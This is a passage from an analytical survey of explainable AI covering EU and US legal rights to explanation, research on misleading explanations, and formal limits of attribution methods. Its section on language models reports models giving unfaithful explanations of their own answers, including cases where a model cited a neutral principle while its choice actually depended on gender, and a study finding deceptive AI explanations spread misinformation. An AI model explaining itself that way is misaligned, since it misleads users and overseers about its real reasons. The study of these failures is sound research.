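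The EU Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that they do. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but withheld further details as a trade secret. The information it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

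Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied the score, while the phone company refused the contract. But in an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court had decided that a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, places CK's case in this category.

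An Austrian court had ruled that CK should get more information, and a second court had to decide what this meant in practice. It appointed an expert, who recommended giving her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check her result.

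The Court of Justice instead started from what the information was for. It compared the language versions of Article 15(1)(h), which are equally valid. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words that mean "useful", the Romanian one means "relevant", and the English word "meaningful" can refer both to how understandable the information is and to its value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary and held that in automated decisions, the main purpose of the right is to let people give their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly if they don't understand the reasons for it.

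The Court concluded from this purpose that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise, easy to find and easy to understand. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of its system does not excuse the company from this duty.

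For example, a student could not contest a predicted grade with a list of the law-school network's 941 weights. But the Court's reasoning does not count against every formula. The stricter lender could explain its decision by stating its two limits on income and debt, because an applicant can follow a rule that short.

The Court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept an explanation that told CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. Such an explanation may leave out data that the company used. Suppose the stricter lender also refuses anybody under 21. A 40-year-old applicant who is told what income and debt would have secured approval would not learn that the lender considers age. To meet the Court's standard, the lender should therefore also list the data it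 used.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must also be true. A plausible surrogate that gives reasons the system did not use would not meet this condition, even if applicants found it easy to understand. The legal test therefore requires explanations to be both faithful to the system and useful to the recipient, two goals that researchers often treat as conflicting.

Checking that the explanation is true is harder for the recipient. If a company thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the recipient may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret. An official can therefore examine the formula, while the recipient gets an account they can understand. But a recipient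 who suspects that the account is false may have to persuade the official to investigate.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The GDPR right does not cover decisions in which a human plays a real part. Article 86 of the EU AI Act of 2024 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) partly fills this large gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. A person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The request goes to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, even if another company built it.

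Article 86 covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for credit assessment, but not systems for critical infrastructure. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it should matter most when an employee makes the final decision with an AI system's advice. Under the accompanying recital (Springlex, *Recital 171 Right to explanation of decision*), the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. This purpose resembles the one that the Court of Justice found in the GDPR.

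Article 13 has a different audience, the deployers of high-risk systems. It requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's intended purpose and accuracy. The sepsis clinicians asked for much of this information, which consists largely of test results and limits on use, not explanations of individual outputs.

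The EU postponed many of the Act's duties in July 2026 through an amendment known as the AI Omnibus. As published on EUR-Lex, the amendment delays Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the duties that the Omnibus postponed, and the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, another law firm's briefing, notes that the Omnibus leaves dates unchanged for duties it does not specifically address. On this reading, people can already use Article 86. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that in practice the article follows the timetable for high-risk systems, which would delay it until December 2027.

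There is a good argument for the later date. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until a court or the European Commission settles the matter, a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

Some applicants may have to wait much longer. If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules begin, the Act generally applies to it only after its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore argue that it has no duty under the Act until it makes such a change to its present scoring model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The GDPR right has no such exception for older systems.

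### What would a refused applicant receive?

US law has required reasons for credit refusals since long before modern machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance stating that lenders that use complex algorithms have the same duty. That duty comes from the Act and does not depend on the guidance.

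These notices, called adverse-action notices, can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B has allowed lenders to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" could be enough. The table shows what the stricter lender might tell the applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 12, both in thousands. The wording is invented, and the example for the AI Act assumes that an employee makes the final decision.

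| Law | A notice that might comply | What the applicant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | "Our reasons were your income and your debt." | Check the two figures for errors |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "We used only your income of 35 and your debt of 12. We would have approved an income of at least 40 with a debt of at most 10." | Check the figures, object to the limits, or work out what to change |
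| AI Act, Article 86 | "Our software advised refusal because of your income and debt. An employee reviewed the advice and followed it for the same reasons." | Check the figures, or object to the software's role |

The lenient lender, which requires only one of the two conditions, could send the same US notice. The applicant would not learn that one lender requires both figures to change and the other only one. Feature attributions had the same weakness when they gave income and debt equal scores for both lenders. The notice can still help someone find a mistake in their credit file.

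The GDPR standard comes closest to requiring an explanation that is useful to its recipient, because the Court of Justice tied the explanation's content to the person's ability to contest the decision. That purpose does not include helping them get a better decision next time. If the lenient lender truthfully told the applicant only that a debt of 10 would have been enough, this might help them contest the refusal, but it would not tell them that they could instead have raised their income to 40.

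Lawyers and computer scientists are still working out how to meet these standards for complex models. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate, and that the law needs a broad reading of "explanation". *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes explanation cards, short documents that accompany an output and set out the explanation and its limitations. It suggests that the cards could help companies comply with Articles 13 and 86.

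None of these laws expressly requires a company to test its explanations on the people who receive them. A judge can decide that a notice is concise and clear even if most applicants misunderstand it. A lender could test whether people understand a notice quite cheaply by giving it to volunteers with a fictional credit file that contains an error, then counting how many find the error and can say why it matters.

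## Can an explanation satisfy users and still mislead them?

A lender's notice can be clear and satisfying and still mislead applicants about why they were refused. This is a problem for the pragmatic turn, because if researchers judge explanations by their effect on users, a persuasive falsehood may score as well as the truth. Harding and colleagues' formula, for example, rewards any answer that leads Bob to replace his roof, true or not. Pragmatists can reply that a falsehood does not help people draw sound inferences, but users often can't tell whether their inferences are sound.

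### Three ways to mislead

An explanation may be *unfaithful*, meaning it misdescribes what the model does. The stricter lender would give an unfaithful explanation if it told an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 12 that an income of 40 would be enough.

An accurate explanation may also create a *false feeling of understanding*. Shapley scores of −1/2 for income and −1/2 for debt are correct for both lenders, but an applicant who sees them may wrongly feel they know how to get a loan.

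Finally, an explanation may be *self-serving*. Suppose the lenient lender, which requires only one of the two conditions, also sells debt advice. It truthfully tells the applicant that a debt of 10 would have been enough for approval, but doesn't mention that an income of 40 would have been too. The applicant then pays for advice they may not have needed.

A developer can detect an unfaithful explanation by comparing it with the model, and a false sense of understanding by testing users. Neither check is certain to catch the lender that sells debt advice. People can also manipulate explanations. According to *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), deceptive systems that explain themselves can strengthen belief in misinformation.

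### Do people need a real reason?

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published an experiment in which a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if she said she had to make copies, which added no information to her request.

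Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to use a mock-up diet app to plan meals for their mother, who wants to lose weight but dislikes salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, and another saw real ones that described how the app used the mother's details. A third saw "placebic" ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

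| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were so small that Eiband and colleagues reported only descriptive results. If four of the 20 people were going to choose the salad anyway, all four would be in the same group of ten by chance about 9% of the time.

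The placebic explanations also had some content. One promised users "the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The group without explanations did not see this promise, and some people in the placebic group mentioned it when explaining their choice. The salad result may therefore show that people believe unsupported claims, rather than that any sentence with "because" persuades them. Eiband and colleagues sensibly suggest that future studies compare real explanations with placebic ones, because comparing real explanations with no explanation cannot show whether the content made the difference.

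Bad explanations do not always persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs had won. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and participants tended towards their own intuitive choices. Good explanations can also reduce trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and found that people trusted a trustworthy system less when they were given full explanations than when they were given none.

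*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. A developer whose accurate model relies on strange patterns may therefore lose users' trust by explaining it honestly, and so has an incentive to show them a more familiar explanation instead.

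### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether feature attributions produce the same illusion.

Their participants, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, played private lenders on a fictional website. A random forest used seven facts about each borrower to predict the risk of default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which each cell's colour showed how much that fact had raised or lowered the prediction, according to SHAP. They could load more requests and try invented ones. They then wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and saw their results. At each stage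 they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A moderator supervised 40 of them by video, and 107 took part online without supervision.

| Average rating of own understanding | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | (not asked) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
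| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Supervised participants answered an average of only 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, and online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, the online group rated their understanding lower than before they had seen any explanations. If participants had been surveyed only right after seeing the explanations, the explanations would have seemed successful.

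The questions were hard, since six required participants to choose the right fifth of the risk scale. People who learn they did badly on a test will naturally lower their rating. The supervised group's ratings are better evidence of an illusion, because they fell as soon as participants tried to describe the model in writing, before anyone had marked their answers. The online group spent less time writing, and their ratings hardly changed then. Nobody took the test without having seen explanations, so the study cannot show how much participants learned from them.

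Chromik and colleagues suspect that attributions encourage the illusion because they don't show how features interact. Someone who has seen how a feature affected predictions for a few borrowers may think they know how it affects predictions for all borrowers.

### Why a clear explanation can end inquiry too early

A false feeling of understanding would matter less if people checked what they had understood. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) suggests why they often don't. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough about something. Nguyen proposes that they often keep thinking while they feel confused and stop once the matter seems clear.

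An explanation can satisfy people and still mislead them because they can feel that they understand something when they do not. Real understanding makes it easier to classify things, see connections and explain them to others. A manipulator can offer ideas that make these tasks feel easy, as a conspiracy theory does when it seems to explain every event. The manipulator has an advantage over an honest explainer, who has to be accurate as well as clear.

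Nguyen does not think people who stop asking questions too early are necessarily lazy or gullible, since relying on shortcuts is reasonable when time is limited. The problem can also arise without anyone trying to manipulate them. He compares it to a superb pastry shop, which is a bad environment for someone trying to eat healthily even though the baker means no harm. Similarly, a developer who simplifies an explanation to help users may stop them from asking the question that would have revealed what it left out.

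The philosopher J. D. Trout recommends that scientists largely ignore the feeling of understanding and test their predictions instead. Nguyen thinks this advice may be right for science but too demanding for people making everyday decisions.

Nguyen calls his view a supposition and argues for it mainly by showing how much it would explain. The view fits the behaviour of Chromik and colleagues' supervised participants, who became less confident when the writing task made them think further. But the study did not test whether they would have stopped thinking sooner without the task.

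### Language models as explainers

Language models can write a clear explanation of almost anything, including a wrong answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions came from academic and professional exams or from trivia quizzes.

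To measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often a person had more confidence in the right one. Guessing would give 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which participants did not see, scored 75% to 78%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that people did not get from the explanations.

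In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had median lengths of 64 to 115 words, the short ones had medians of 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but were no better at telling which answers were right. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest.

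The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 got only about half of the exam questions right. People used to better answers would have been overconfident whatever the explanations said. This does not explain the effect of length, because the same questions appeared with explanations of every length. Newer models are much more accurate, but that does not make readers better at judging a long explanation.

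When "I am not sure" appeared only with answers to which the model gave a low probability, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the model, but they might still have known when to ask an expert.

*Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, a conference poster by Aslanov (2025), reports that using ChatGPT magnifies the illusion of explanatory depth. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) instead see language models as an opportunity. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, they propose "Explanatory AI", systems that use generative AI to explain things in terms of the user's own field, adapt to the user, and put comprehension before transparency. Such a system answers "Why does this make sense?" rather than "How did the model arrive at this output?" It can teach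 a subject independently of any AI decision or translate the results of methods such as SHAP. They would let designers put "contextual plausibility" before strict correspondence to the algorithm where appropriate, with stricter checks where errors could do serious harm.

The evidence for this proposal comes from interviews with six nursing staff in German home care, whom the researchers also observed at work, and from interviews with six AI experts. The nursing staff wanted plain language, videos and help with wording their records. The study recorded these needs and preferences but did not measure whether anyone understood more or made better decisions. The systems it describes are mock-ups.

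Meske and colleagues report that the staff never said they wanted to understand how an algorithm works, and conclude that faithfulness to the model is the wrong target for such users. But much of what the staff requested, such as a video on applying a bandage, would explain nursing rather than an AI's output. Some staff also felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation" even if they did not fully understand the system. Meske and colleagues count this in favour of brief explanations, but it could equally be a false sense of understanding.

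Plausibility is a reasonable standard when users can check the explanation against something other than the model. In one of the mock-ups, a program warns that two medicines together increase the risk of bleeding. A pharmacist can look this up, and if the interaction is real, it is a good reason to follow the warning even if the program produced the warning in some other way. But a nurse who wants to know whether the program took account of the patient's kidney disease needs a faithful answer.

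Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that the timing, tone and history of a conversation are part of an explanation and affect whether it works. They present imagined scenarios rather than an experiment. In one, a student keeps misreading which term of an equation to isolate, and an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation three times, where a human tutor would have tried something else.

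In another scenario, David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that it prioritized family-friendly parks because he had mentioned a child and a preference for the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he cannot tell whether these facts led to the recommendation or whether the assistant used them to justify it afterwards. Mathur and Desai acknowledge that an explanation that fits the conversation so well may lead him to trust it too much.

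### Do language models give their real reasons?

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe language models' explanations of their own answers as "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They argue that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, with no access to the process that produced the answer. They also cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

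Faithfulness is hard to test in a language model. A common method is to remove the words that the explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. But a model may change its answer because a comma is missing, or give different answers to the same input. It may also still classify a review as positive after every word that expressed a feeling is gone.

In 2025, Anthropic wrote in the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, quote this admission and propose a test based on prediction. They gave a language model a case, such as a description of a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the share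 of correct predictions, the explanation's score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

If predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, which is the share of errors the explanations removed.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The researchers infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. This is evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim, but it isn't decisive, because the same weights produce the answer and the explanation. Both may therefore reflect the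 same tendencies even if the model cannot observe its own workings.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Someone who read only the first answer would have seen a respectable principle, with no sign that gender affected the choice.

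When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading if the two cases differed in education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had no such effect, so the models did not generally seem to be hiding embarrassing reasons. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

Two other papers show that the wording of a prompt can change an explanation without making it more accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text to show what would have changed their decision. Larger models more often made edits that did change it, but prompts that guided models with a rationale produced edits that were closer to human reasoning and less faithful. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that models' statements about their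 own state, such as "I'm uncertain", can shift with the wording while the state stays the same. A model's own statements alone are therefore not a reliable way to tell users how sure it is, and Steyvers and colleagues used the model's probabilities instead.

Mayne and colleagues' results are the most encouraging of these, but their predictors were language models, and people might learn less from the same explanations. Each case was also a short list of facts with two possible answers, unlike David's request for travel advice.

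### Does deception fail the pragmatists' own test?

Mayne and colleagues' test of faithfulness measures whether an observer can draw correct what-if inferences, which is close to what pragmatists ask of an explanation. If Nyrup and Robinson's definition required correct inferences, it would exclude persuasive falsehoods such as the astrological account of a coma. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want explanations that people can act on, and say that an unfaithful one "cannot be safely acted upon". The objection therefore applies to researchers who measure satisfaction or trust, but not to those who measure correct inferences.

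This is a good answer for someone who can check the inferences, but users often cannot. Suppose the stricter lender refuses 40 people and tells all of them that they needed an income of at least 40. Ten already earn that much, so they can see the explanation is false. The other 30 earn less and find it plausible. It is also good advice for 24 of them, because their debts are low enough. The remaining six owe more than 10, and they will not find out that their debts matter until they have raised their income, reapplied and been refused again. Until then, all 30 may be equally satisfied. A test of their inferences would find the six errors only if whoever marks it knows the lender's real rule.

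Users of a language model can sometimes roughly check an explanation themselves. David could start a new conversation, leave out the child and see whether the recommendation changes. He would have to repeat this several times, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Even if the recommendation stayed the same, the child might have been a real reason for it, since David's preference for the outdoors could have been enough to produce it. A rejected loan applicant usually cannot rerun the lender's model and depends on an auditor or regulator to do so.

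Requiring correct inferences is also not enough to catch the lender that sells debt advice. The applicant correctly infers that a debt of 10 would have got them the loan. But if they assume that the lender is trying to help, as the listener does in Harding and colleagues' model, they will also infer that a higher income would not have been enough. The second inference is false, but a test would reveal this only if it included a question about income. Nyrup and Robinson let whoever claims that a system is explainable choose the purpose, so the lender could leave that question out. To prevent this, someone other than the lender has to decide what applicants should be able to work out.

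## Does the field need formal tests of correctness?

Anyone who tests what applicants have learned from an explanation must know the right answers in advance. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that for most explanation methods nobody has defined a right answer. Researchers usually design an algorithm, then show on a few datasets that it seems useful. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, never defined which features LIME should highlight, so nobody can say that it has highlighted the wrong ones.

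Haufe and colleagues want developers to state what a reader may conclude from a score, and under which assumptions. LIME minimises a stated quantity, and SHAP rests on a proof that only Shapley values have certain properties, but neither the quantity nor the proof provides this information.

### A useful feature that carries no information

Haufe and colleagues make their case with features that improve a model's predictions without being informative themselves. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure. Blood pressure also rises with age, but the disease is equally common at every age. Let $z$ be the part of a patient's blood pressure that comes from the disease and $d$ the part that comes from age. The two are independent, and each has an average of zero. A model receives two inputs, the blood pressure reading $x_1 = z + d$ and the age-related part $x_2 = d$, which a doctor can look up in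 a table. It calculates

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = z,$$

which is exactly right for every patient.

For a patient with $z = 2$ and $d = 3$, the inputs are 5 and 3, and the output is 2. The Shapley calculation here replaces a missing input with its average, zero. Revealing the blood pressure raises the output by 5 and revealing the age lowers it by 3, in either order, so the scores are 5 and −3. Yet age alone gives no information about the disease, so a doctor who knew only that $d = 3$ could do no better than guess the average, $z = 0$.

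Statisticians call a feature like age a suppressor variable. The model needs it to remove the irrelevant part of the blood pressure reading.

Some versions of SHAP replace a missing input with an estimate based on the known input, which makes the score smaller but does not remove it. If $z$ and $d$ have the same distribution, the estimate for a reading of 5 is that 2.5 comes from the disease. Blood pressure then scores (2.5 + 2)/2 = 2.25, and age scores (0 − 0.5)/2 = −0.25.

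The score of −3 is faithful to the model. Changing the age entry from 3 to 0 while leaving the blood pressure at 5 would raise the output from 2 to 5. Researchers often check faithfulness by removing a feature and seeing whether accuracy falls. Age would pass this check, because without it the output becomes $z + d$, which is wrong by $d$.

But someone looking for a cause might wrongly conclude from the score that age protects against the disease, when it has no effect on it. The score also misleads someone looking for a place to intervene. When a person gets older, both inputs rise by the same amount and the output stays the same, so the score describes a change in age alone that can be made in the data but can't happen in a patient. Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness. The smallest change that brings the output to zero lowers the blood pressure by 1 and raises the age entry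 by 1. A drug could lower the blood pressure, and the output with it, but the patient would still have the disease.

Following Rudin's advice to use a model that people can read would not help either, since this one is already just a single subtraction. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even simple models are ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know how the data arose.

One proposed minimum requirement is the *statistical association property*, under which a method may call a feature important only if the feature is statistically associated with what the model predicts. Shapley values, LIME, counterfactuals and several methods based on derivatives can all violate it. A method called Pattern, which relates a linear model to each input separately, meets it in one example and gives age a score of zero.

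The requirement is too strict for some discoveries. Imagine two genes, each carried independently by half the population, that cause a disease only in people who have exactly one of them. Half the carriers of either gene get the disease, and so do half the non-carriers, so neither gene alone is associated with it. A method that meets the requirement would have to score both genes at zero, although together they determine who falls ill. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention that researchers hope to find unknown genetic interactions with explanation methods. To cover such cases, the requirement would have to apply to features in combination.

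### Do heatmaps show what a network has learned?

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that a heatmap had exposed an image classifier using a photographer's watermark as a shortcut to distinguish horses from cars. The watermark was more common in one of the two classes. Many researchers took this as evidence that heatmaps reveal what a model has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the heatmap would have highlighted the watermark anyway. Haufe co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support for his argument.

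Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs, which differed only in a translucent watermark. The table gives each network's score, which is the chance that it rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Training pictures | Dogs with watermark | Cats with watermark | Score on similar pictures | Score when half of each class has the watermark |
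|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 80% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The first kind of network had clearly learned the shortcut, because its score fell sharply when the watermark no longer indicated a dog. A useful heatmap should therefore look different for this kind of network.

The importance assigned to the watermark hardly depended on how the network had been trained. With five common attribution methods, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was present. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the network came from the shortcut group or the balanced group explained 2% or 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which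 doesn't use the network, produced similar pictures.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that bright pixels had low numbers instead of high ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but the watermark now lowered the importance that two of the methods assigned to the area in all three groups. When they made whole pictures lighter or darker, the results also suggested that the methods mostly responded to conspicuous features.

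Some of the importance assigned to the watermarks may still have been faithful. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks must have affected their outputs. Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of each score, which might have shown whether the watermark counted towards "dog". But someone using their measure to look for a shortcut could barely have distinguished the networks that had one from those trained on balanced pictures. Running each network on the same photograph with and without the watermark would be a more direct test.

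### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

A defender of attributions could reply that they describe the model, not the disease or the animal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that they can fail at this too. Their results cover methods that have two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the reference cases.
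- *Linearity*: if a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method that adds up derivatives along a path from a reference case.

For example, a lender's model that uses only income might give an output of 0.4 for an applicant with an income of 35 and 0.8 for a reference customer with an income of 50. Completeness requires the applicant's income score to be 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, whatever the model outputs for incomes in between. An income of 38 would get 0.48 if the output rises steadily, but might get 0.3 if the output dips before it rises. The score is −0.4 in both cases, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether earning a little more would help.

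Linearity extends this reasoning to models with many features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a person who sees only the scores has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing when they infer whether raising a feature raises the output, or whether the output responds to that feature at all. They make these assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value.
- The reference cases include values outside the range that the person is asking about.
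- The model could be any of a large class of functions, including many made of straight segments joined together. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The result does not hold for linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. For extremely small changes, the plain derivative gives the right answer, while SHAP and integrated gradients may fail because they also depend on distant reference cases.

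The theorem is about the worst case. A method can be right about most models and still fail by this standard if it is wrong about some, so the theorem does not show that SHAP is as bad as a coin toss in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in a calculation for simple polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. In general, a score of zero does not justify that conclusion.

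Their remedy is to define the question and then run the model many times. The applicant who wants to know about an income of 38 needs only one more run.

### Consistency and prediction as tests

Researchers often have no right answer to compare an explanation with, so some philosophers have proposed other tests. Schuster and Boge suggest testing for robustness, meaning that a method should explain similar cases or models similarly and clearly different ones differently. Methods that pass this test and share the same goal should also agree with one another. They present these conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They ran no experiments of their own, but they cite studies in which popular methods fail. In one, adding a constant to every input changed some saliency maps but not the network's prediction.

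A test requiring different models to have different explanations would have exposed the problem with the watermark heatmaps, which looked much alike for networks that had learned different things. Checking whether methods agree would not have helped with the blood pressure model, because the derivative, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP all give age a negative score. A doctor who consulted all four would only become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

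Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. For the stricter lender, the derivative and the Shapley value differ because the derivative concerns a tiny change, while the Shapley value concerns a comparison with another customer. Schuster and Boge allow for this by comparing only methods with the same goal. But to know whether two methods have the same goal, researchers need the precise problem statements that Haufe and colleagues find missing.

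Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, propose that an explanation that uses a model to learn about the world should make a prediction that its rivals do not, and that researchers should check this prediction with new data. Otherwise the explanation may be a "just so story", a plausible account that someone could have invented for any result.

They illustrate this with scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. If any citrus juice cured scurvy, boiled juice should have worked, but it failed, as it would if the cure was a substance that boiling destroys. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic remedy.

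The same approach works for the age score of −3. One hypothesis is that age protects against the disease, and a rival is that the model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Both fit the score, but only the first predicts that the disease is rarer among older people, which a survey could check. Boge and Mosig adopt a formula for how well a hypothesis $H$ explains new evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \text{not } E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)}.$$

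The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the two hypotheses are the only candidates and start out equally likely. A survey is 95% likely to find equal rates at all ages if the correction hypothesis is true, and 5% likely if the protection hypothesis is true. Finding equal rates would raise the probability of the correction hypothesis from 50% to 95%, and finding unequal rates would lower it to 5%. The correction hypothesis therefore scores (0.95 − 0.05)/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9 as an explanation of equal rates.

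This is a good standard for medical research, but it does not help an applicant who has a month to contest a refusal and cannot run a survey.

### The proposal to move beyond explainable AI

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group of nearly 50 researchers that includes Haufe, propose giving up a large part of the field. They argue that post-hoc explanations of complex models should no longer be used to win users' trust. They distinguish two levels that they think the field has confused.

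At the practical level, subject experts test a black box and certify its outputs without explaining them. The proposal's example, like Alex London's, is a drug that doctors use safely without fully understanding it, in this case acetaminophen (paracetamol). Other users then rely on the subject experts, as patients rely on a pharmacist. At the scientific level, researchers look for true explanations and hold them to the usual standards of evidence. Developers can keep using tools such as SHAP to study and repair models, as long as they don't present the results as explanations of the world.

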